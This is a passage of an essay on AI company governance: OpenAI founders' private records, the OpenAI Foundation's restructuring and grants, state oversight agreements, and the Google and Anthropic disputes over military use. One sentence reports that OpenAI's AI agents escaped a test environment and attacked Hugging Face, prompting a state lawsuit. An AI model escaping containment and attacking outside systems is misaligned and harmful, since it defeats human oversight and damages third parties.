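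The longer extract does less to explain some other lines. In September Altman had told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman had sent word that he would like to continue with it. In November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". In writing "correctly", he conceded, at least to himself, that the accusation would have some truth in it.

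But the founders hadn't settled on a plan to deceive Musk, either. The same entry lists their options in order: a public benefit corporation with suitable controls, then a nonprofit with plenty of money, then leaving to start something else. Sutskever said he could be happy in a nonprofit. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit. In January 2018 he told Musk only that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, which left open the possibility that it wouldn't.

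Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and called this "pretty morally bankrupt". *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* (Loizos, 2026) reports that he said at the trial that the remark was about whether to remove Musk from the board. They didn't remove him, and he had left of his own accord by the time OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary without him, sixteen months after the entry. Before the announcement, Altman had sent Musk draft terms, but Musk didn't reply.

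### Private concern about safety

The founders also worried about safety when no customers or regulators were listening. In November 2015, Altman proposed to Musk that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman were about to accept Musk's terms when they wrote to him and Altman that the deal would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wanted to avoid a dictatorship, and they offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if that would help them work with Musk. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not questioned Musk's control earlier because they had let the thought of making money in two or three years drive their decisions.

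This evidence is unusual because two people noticed that their interests had distorted their judgment and said so before the deal was done. They were negotiating, so high-minded reasons for refusing an offer were useful to them. But if they had only wanted to sound noble, they would have had little reason to admit that they had been thinking about money.

Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk is more ambiguous. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote, and listed what OpenAI had to do to keep it. It should try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and "be perceived" as serving the research community. In the same list he wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. Musk had used similar language in a call the previous September, saying that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground"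 as they moved away from a pure nonprofit.

So men who ended up on opposite sides of the lawsuit both valued a good reputation as an asset, and both seem to have believed they deserved it. This is consistent with Niebuhr's account. Brockman's email also gives a practical reason why the reputation mattered. When OpenAI lost recruits, it was almost always because other employers paid more, and a noble mission helped make up for the lower pay.

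### What OpenAI told donors, Microsoft and the public

In March 2018, weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about the donors, but he wasn't writing to support a lawsuit.

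A year later Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the new subsidiary and told him that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion for a right to as much as $20 billion in profits. According to the January order, investors as a group could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what was left, and there was no evidence that Altman told Musk this. Musk could not have learned from Altman's statement how much investors stood to gain, though an honest person might have written it as a warning that the venture could fail, since the caps set only the most that investors could receive.

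The sharpest contrast between private and public statements dates from 2022 and 2023. In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". About a year later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he publicly praised the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests. The plan had a legal motive, to reduce the risk that a charity was improperly benefiting private parties, and Altman may have changed his mind. OpenAI ultimately left the nonprofit in control. Even so, readers in 2023 would have wanted to know that Altman had recently proposed ending the safeguard he was praising.

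### Personal stakes

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, about 30 times the sum in his 2017 note. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026) reports that when he asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for money in OpenAI's early days, he told her he was personally donating $100,000, but he never did.

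Brockman's stake now gives him an enormous personal interest in OpenAI judging commercial growth to be good for humanity. It doesn't show why he made any particular decision. Nobody in 2017 could have known that OpenAI would become so valuable, and an idealist in his position would have ended up just as rich.

Altman and Brockman had also invested in Helion, a nuclear energy company that OpenAI considered doing business with. Zilis, who had joined OpenAI's board, testified that the idea of a deal "felt super out of left field" because Helion had no product yet (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but the two investments are a matter of fact. OpenAI needs a lot of electricity, and a deal with Helion might have benefited both the company and its leaders.

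A standard way to handle an executive's conflict of interest is to disclose it and have other people make the decision. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. This arrangement can't stop staff from knowing what their chief executive owns.

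### How much private records can prove

The founders argued at length about dictatorship and extinction when they wrote to each other, which one would not expect if they had thought the mission was only publicity. That is fairly good evidence against deliberate deception about the mission as a whole. The evidence for their candour about the nonprofit form is weaker. At least Brockman seems to have regarded that form as negotiable while Musk was still hearing reassurances, and the founders could have misled him about it while sincerely wanting to benefit humanity.

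Brockman's unease is consistent with a sincere aim under pressure, since he noticed the conflict and felt bad about it. Self-deception is much harder to rule out. Sutskever and Brockman had good reasons to deny Musk control of AGI, but their refusal also preserved their own influence, and even they might not have known which mattered more to them.

Lawyers also choose which documents a jury sees. Suppose an honest founder writes one greedy sentence per hundred pages of a diary and a greedy founder writes ten. Over 2,000 pages, the honest founder writes 20 such sentences and the greedy founder writes 200. An opposing lawyer could find five to quote in either diary, so the quotations would hardly help a juror tell the founders apart unless the juror also knew how common such sentences were.

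Musk's side quoted him as insisting, on a call, that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of the call, Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a philanthropic venture that was also some kind of corporation. The judge's order repeats the short version. OpenAI's longer extracts are a useful correction, but OpenAI also chose which passages to include.

Private notes may also record wishes that the writer never acts on. Brockman described his as an attempt to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. His notes are much weaker evidence about Altman, who has had more power over OpenAI. Most of the revealing documents date from 2017 and early 2018, when OpenAI had fewer than a hundred employees and no product to sell. Outsiders may never get such candid records of its later decisions, because executives who have seen a colleague's diary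 read in court will probably be more careful about what they write.

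## The OpenAI Foundation: giving money and giving up control

Niebuhr expected dominant groups to share money more readily than power. OpenAI is a good test of this because it once promised the public both. In 2019 it said that it would cap investors' returns, that everything above the cap would go to its nonprofit, and that the nonprofit would govern the business. The nonprofit has since become very rich on paper but has lost some of its authority over the business.

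### The cap on profits

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI called this a first step towards ensuring that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and said it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invested $10 million. The cap would take effect only after the investment had returned $1 billion. If it returned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. If it returned $900 million, 90 times the original investment, the nonprofit would get nothing.

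The 100-fold cap applied only to the earliest backers, who included Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation belonging to Reid Hoffman. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not among them. OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single-digit multiples. The same post cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and is about six times as high after ten.

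### Shares in place of the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion. It had reportedly owned about 2% before that.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The judge in Musk's lawsuit wrote that investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the rest. Suppose that exactly $250 billion was owed to everyone else, and ignore the nonprofit's old 2% and any shares the company issues later. The nonprofit would then receive:

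| Total profits paid out | Under the caps | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and much worse if OpenAI builds something that transforms the economy, which is the outcome the Foundation's mission is about. However, the old promise may already have been worth much less than it sounded. If the caps really were going to rise by 20% a year, the $250 billion would have grown to about $1.5 trillion within ten years, and the nonprofit would have received nothing from a trillion dollars of profit.

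The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has called the extra shares significant but did not say how many there would be, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Transformer also cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. Outsiders can't check his estimate or OpenAI's view that the deal was fair without knowing the terms of the warrant and the old caps. Delaware's attorney general, however, hired an investment bank to examine the deal and chose not to object to it.

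In a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), Altman defended the change by saying that capped profits had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is a reasonable argument about raising money, since investors can buy uncapped shares elsewhere, but a weaker one about who deserves the profits, because the public's claim on an enormous fortune doesn't depend on how many companies are trying to make one. Taylor (2025) gave a better reason in *Built to benefit everyone*: the nonprofit would have money to spend before AGI arrives.

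### What the Foundation owns and gives away

In a tax filing that became public in December 2026, OpenAI valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion as of 31 December 2025. The holdings have almost certainly gained value since then. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times' report on the filing, divides the total into $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

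The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of the $167 billion it owned at the end of the year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first large round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Most large American foundations have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply to it because it is legally a public charity.

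But the comparison for 2025 is harsh, because the Foundation received its shares only in late October and can't pay grantees with unsold stock. Its record for 2026 is better. In March it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. The Foundation has so far kept its promise, and the $1 billion is about 0.6% of its assets. OpenAI has given no timetable for a larger commitment of $25 billion.

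The OpenAI Foundation lists three main programmes. One uses AI to speed up research on diseases, starting with Alzheimer's. Another, on "AI resilience", covers children's safety, defences against biological threats, and independent testing of AI models. The third helps charities and community groups use AI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor named the programmes' leaders. The head of the disease programme came from another grantmaker, but an OpenAI co-founder runs the resilience programme and a former OpenAI vice president runs the one for charities.

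The Foundation's stake in OpenAI matters most for its work on resilience. Good independent testing will sometimes find dangerous faults in OpenAI's models, which could reduce the company's sales and the value of the Foundation's shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that the Foundation might avoid such research and instead retrain unemployed people by teaching them to use ChatGPT.

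At least one grant suggests that the Foundation doesn't use its money to silence critics. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of religious and community groups that belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI. The network's director told the Chronicle that the grant came with only the usual restrictions on charities' advocacy, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. But OpenAI had subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics during Musk's lawsuit to look for links to him.

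### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which its nonprofit would lose control of the company and become a well-funded charity for health, education and science. This matches Niebuhr's prediction almost exactly. Former employees and charities protested. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had legal authority over its charitable assets. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said discussions with the two attorneys general had influenced the decision.

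Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Any change to the company's mission needs the Foundation's approval. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

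These commitments are much firmer than a mission statement, and by Pettit's standard they are promises. But they are weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to be bound, because the officials could have gone to court if it had refused. This fits Niebuhr's view that power yields to other power.

The agreement also bears on OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival, which Altman left out of his April 2026 principles. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists as one condition that the company will use the principles in the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise, so Altman's omission can't have cancelled it. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

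The nonprofit still has less control than it did before 2025. It used to manage the business through its board, and investors signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns. Now the mission automatically comes first only in decisions about safety and security. On prices, lobbying or military sales, the company's directors may weigh it against profit. Other shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the directors in a year by a two-thirds vote. As long as the Foundation holds 26% of the shares and objects, the holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for the dismissal.

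### Nine directors on two boards

The Foundation's power over the company depends on whether its directors are willing to use it. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, which OpenAI said would "avoid fragmented governance". Shared directors know the business well, and a board of outsiders might learn about a dangerous model too late. But shared directors also have to judge, on behalf of the mission, decisions they have just made for a company that is trying to grow.

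California gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI under human control. Two bankers had joined both boards in July, so nine of the Foundation's 11 directors then served on both. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which might have meant that an existing director should leave the company's board. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly meets that requirement.

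Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A company that only wanted good publicity could have found a less outspoken candidate. But OpenAI also needed to restore confidence after July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If his committee delayed a valuable product and the company accepted the loss, that would be much better evidence of independence than his appointment.

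In October 2026 a group of critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* on the first year of the agreement. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The critics call Christiano's appointment a last-minute public relations move and point to business deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders have personal stakes. They also fault OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement and closing safety teams.

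The critics are right that the boards overlap, but some of their other claims are weaker. Their claim that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring conflicts with their own fuller account, in which the closures took place over roughly two years. They also write that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. California's text contains no such rule, though it does require the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests.

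OpenAI generally answers its critics by saying that it obeys the law and that they have the facts wrong. In May 2025 it told California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. Legal compliance doesn't answer the critics' complaint about the boards, which is that the legal minimum is too low. Taylor responds to the charge of divided loyalty by saying that a more valuable company gives the Foundation more to spend. This is true of the Foundation's funding, but it doesn't address cases where the safe decision would make the company less valuable.

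### Who speaks for humanity

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general who legally represents them is therefore elected by the voters of a state with about one million residents.

In a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, Altman said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. No such board exists. The Foundation's directors choose their successors, and when OpenAI has consulted the public, it has kept the final decision for itself.

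In 2025, OpenAI created a commission to give non-binding advice on the nonprofit's future. The members, who included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, held forums across California. They recommended a $50 million community fund, which OpenAI created. They also called for a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the company's commercial needs, but most of the directors still serve on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards. The commission disbanded after it reported.

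OpenAI has also asked people how its models should behave. In 2023 it gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 that applied from 113 countries, to design ways of collecting public views. Each team recruited its own participants. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank answers to sensitive questions, and compared their choices with its written rules for its models. As a result, it changed some of the rules, postponed other changes and rejected some.

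Anthropic ran a more complete experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults helped write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. A survey company chose them to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers kept the statements that had support across groups with different opinions, then rewrote them as instructions for a model.

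About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public emphasized balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution was less biased on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic did not release that model as a product, but in 2024 it added a principle about respect for people with disabilities to Claude 3's constitution.

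This showed that ordinary people can write workable rules for an AI model, and at least one of their ideas reached millions of users. But the participants came from a country with about 4% of the world's people, and Anthropic decided which of their principles to adopt. Participants in these experiments were never asked whether to build a more powerful model, when to release it or what to do with the profits. In Niebuhr's terms, they received a small share in the product and almost no power over the company.

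### The case against wider control

A defender of the companies could say that the public isn't equipped to make such decisions. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a technical question, the evidence may be secret, and the answer may be needed within hours. A thousand people chosen at random would probably do worse than Christiano. Niebuhr warned that privileged groups exaggerate their special ability, but expertise is still real. This argument supports letting experts decide about particular releases much more than it supports letting a company's directors choose the experts, since voters regularly elect governments that appoint specialists in subjects the voters don't understand.

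Wider control might also make it harder to raise money. OpenAI told California in 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure. If careful companies run short of money while careless ones don't, humanity could gain more influence over a company that no longer matters. Griffin (2025) similarly argues in *Who should control AI?* that OpenAI's good behaviour achieves little if other companies build unsafe AI.

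Investors' more basic complaint is that directors with a mission answer to nobody. When the Business Roundtable promised in 2019 to serve all stakeholders, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, replied that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one". Shareholders can see whether a director has made them money and vote against one who hasn't, but there is no agreed measure of whether a director has benefited humanity, and people in general have no vote. A director could therefore use the mission to excuse laziness, bad judgment or a personal feud.

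The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 partly supports this complaint, since the board had no legal duty to persuade anyone. But the revolt that brought him back showed that the directors had less power than the complaint implies. The board didn't answer to the public, and it couldn't act against the people whose work and money the company needed. Adding directors with the same mission wouldn't solve either problem.

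Griffin proposes letting employees elect the board. Her model is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose employees can hold shares with extra votes. This has advantages, because employees know what their company is building and have often exposed wrongdoing. But AI researchers own shares that may be worth millions of dollars. Their votes would spread power from a few insiders to a few thousand, and the rest of humanity would be no better represented.

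Pope Leo XIV seeks a remedy outside the companies in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. According to *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, a Hastings Center essay by the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick, Leo thinks AI is not inherently evil but can't be morally neutral either. He favours more open intellectual property, partly to keep power over AI from being concentrated in a very small, rich group. He also calls for regulation "capable of upholding justice and curbing the distorting effects of technological power".

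Unlike grants, both remedies would move decisions away from companies. Openness has a serious drawback, because a company can't take back a dangerous model once it has published it. Regulation partly addresses the investors' complaint, since voters can remove the politicians who write the rules. California has already gone beyond supervising the 2025 agreement. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety claims and the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee. The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which would apply even to a company that had never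 claimed to benefit humanity.

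## Military contracts: Google's withdrawn pledge and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments both regulate AI companies and buy from them, and the US military has pressed companies to sell it AI with fewer restrictions. Google and Anthropic had both set limits on military use. Google dropped its limits in 2025. Anthropic kept two of its limits in 2026, and the government blacklisted it.

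### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the following month, Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then said it would not renew the contract. It published a set of AI principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

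Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It listed four kinds of technology it would not build, including weapons, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The pledge probably cost Google little at the time. Leaked emails reportedly showed that its staff hoped Maven would eventually bring in up to $250 million a year, less than 0.2% of the parent company's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion. If Google had continued with Maven, it would have lost researchers. Niebuhr expected powerful groups to yield to other power, and Google's staff had some because they were hard to replace.

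### The 2025 revision

Google replaced the principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was one of the two executives who announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. The full text of the new version is in Google's *AI Principles*:

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google "will not design or deploy" technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | Not mentioned |
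| Surveillance | Google will not build technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its work with those principles |
| Overall harm | Where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

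Google thus kept its commitment to weigh benefits against risks but dropped its promises to rule out certain applications of AI regardless of the benefits. It explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that bodies such as the G7 had published frameworks companies could follow, and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, in which "democracies should lead in AI development".

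The first two reasons do little to explain why Google withdrew the pledge. A general-purpose model is not mainly a weapon, so Google could have sold one to an army without breaking the 2018 rule. General frameworks for managing risk also don't replace a promise not to make weapons. The argument from competition is relevant to military work, and Google could add that it said in 2018 it would adapt as it learned. But the announcement never mentions weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the two versions to find out what Google had removed.

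Google was only partly open about the change, because it published the new principles without saying which promises it was withdrawing. The omission is more noticeable because Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders reportedly insisted, when Google bought the company in 2014, that nobody use its technology for military purposes. Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind, as many people did about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

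### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, details what followed.

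In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that he thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that AI made surveillance possible in ways existing law did not foresee. As Amodei (2026) later explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

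On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the clause. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days later and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He noted that the threats were contradictory, because Hegseth was calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

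The Pentagon had a serious argument, since elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights and a software company does not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a vital technology. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. But Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. Once the department had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it.

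### The penalties and the two lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that this, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from a supplier of chips that it needed to survive. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March excluded Anthropic only from work on national security systems.

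Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

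The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the other law and sided with the Pentagon two to one on 25 September. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model would shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

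On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force.

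### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI named three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores (reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, 2026). OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

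But the contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows "all lawful purposes", which is essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. As safeguards, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and uses its own filters, which it says let it check that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing the law. The newsletter *Perfectly Transparent* includes this answer, but its writer was unsure whether the clause was as strong as it looked. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data that the government buys.

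Anthropic's terms were thus stricter than OpenAI's, but only OpenAI had some way to check whether the department was complying. Outsiders can't easily tell which arrangement protects people better. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered no proof that its limits would hold. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

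OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also told the government that Anthropic should not receive the label, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. OpenAI had little to lose by saying so once it had its own contract, but a company that cared only about beating Anthropic could have kept quiet.

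Google had already removed the rules that might have led to a similar dispute. Its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon opened for its staff in December 2025. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services permit any lawful use, so any later Google agreement would have to permit it too. In February, Google (2026) wrote that its revised principles continued to guide its work.

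### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was small for Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The penalties could have cost it much more. These amounts overlap, and the last one is an assumption:

| Possible loss | Amount per year | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | Up to $100 million | 0.7% |
| Expected fall in public-sector revenue | About $150 million | 1.1% |
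| A lasting boycott by military contractors | $3 billion (assumed) | 21% |

The second figure comes from AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, which also lists early damage. One customer paused a $15 million deal, and two financial firms refused to sign deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will. The third row quantifies Anthropic's statement in court that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

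Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, because it had to show that it would suffer harm. Amodei (2026) was more reassuring to customers, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. Both statements could be true, although together they look like the habit Brunsson described of telling each audience what it wants to hear. The law did not require most customers to leave, but some might have left out of fear. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts.

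The cost test depends on what Anthropic expected when it refused. Its leaders knew about the threats, but they may have thought that Hegseth was bluffing or that a court would stop him. If they were sure of losing $100 million and saw a one-in-four chance of losing another $3 billion, their expected loss was $850 million ($100 million + 0.25 × $3 billion), or about 6% of a year's revenue.

### What Anthropic may have gained

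Anthropic could have recovered some of that loss from customers who admired the refusal. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. At $20 a month per subscriber, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 million new subscribers to recover $850 million a year, even if serving them cost nothing. But it sells mostly to businesses, and while some of them may like a supplier that keeps its terms under pressure, others will avoid one that is fighting the White House.

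Keeping its staff was probably worth more to Anthropic. It recruits people partly through its mission, and Google's experience with Maven had shown that researchers may resign over military work. Giving in would therefore have hurt Anthropic too, so its net loss from refusing is the loss from refusing minus the loss from giving in. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This suggests that the refusal impressed the kind of people Anthropic wants to hire, though signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs.

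Amodei also chose to refuse in public, which raised both the risk and the possible reward. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter discussing his statement wondered why he hadn't left Hegseth an easier way to back down. Another replied that a company giving up a military contract might as well get good publicity for it. If Judge Lin is right that the government was punishing public criticism, Anthropic might have lost only the contract had Amodei refused quietly.

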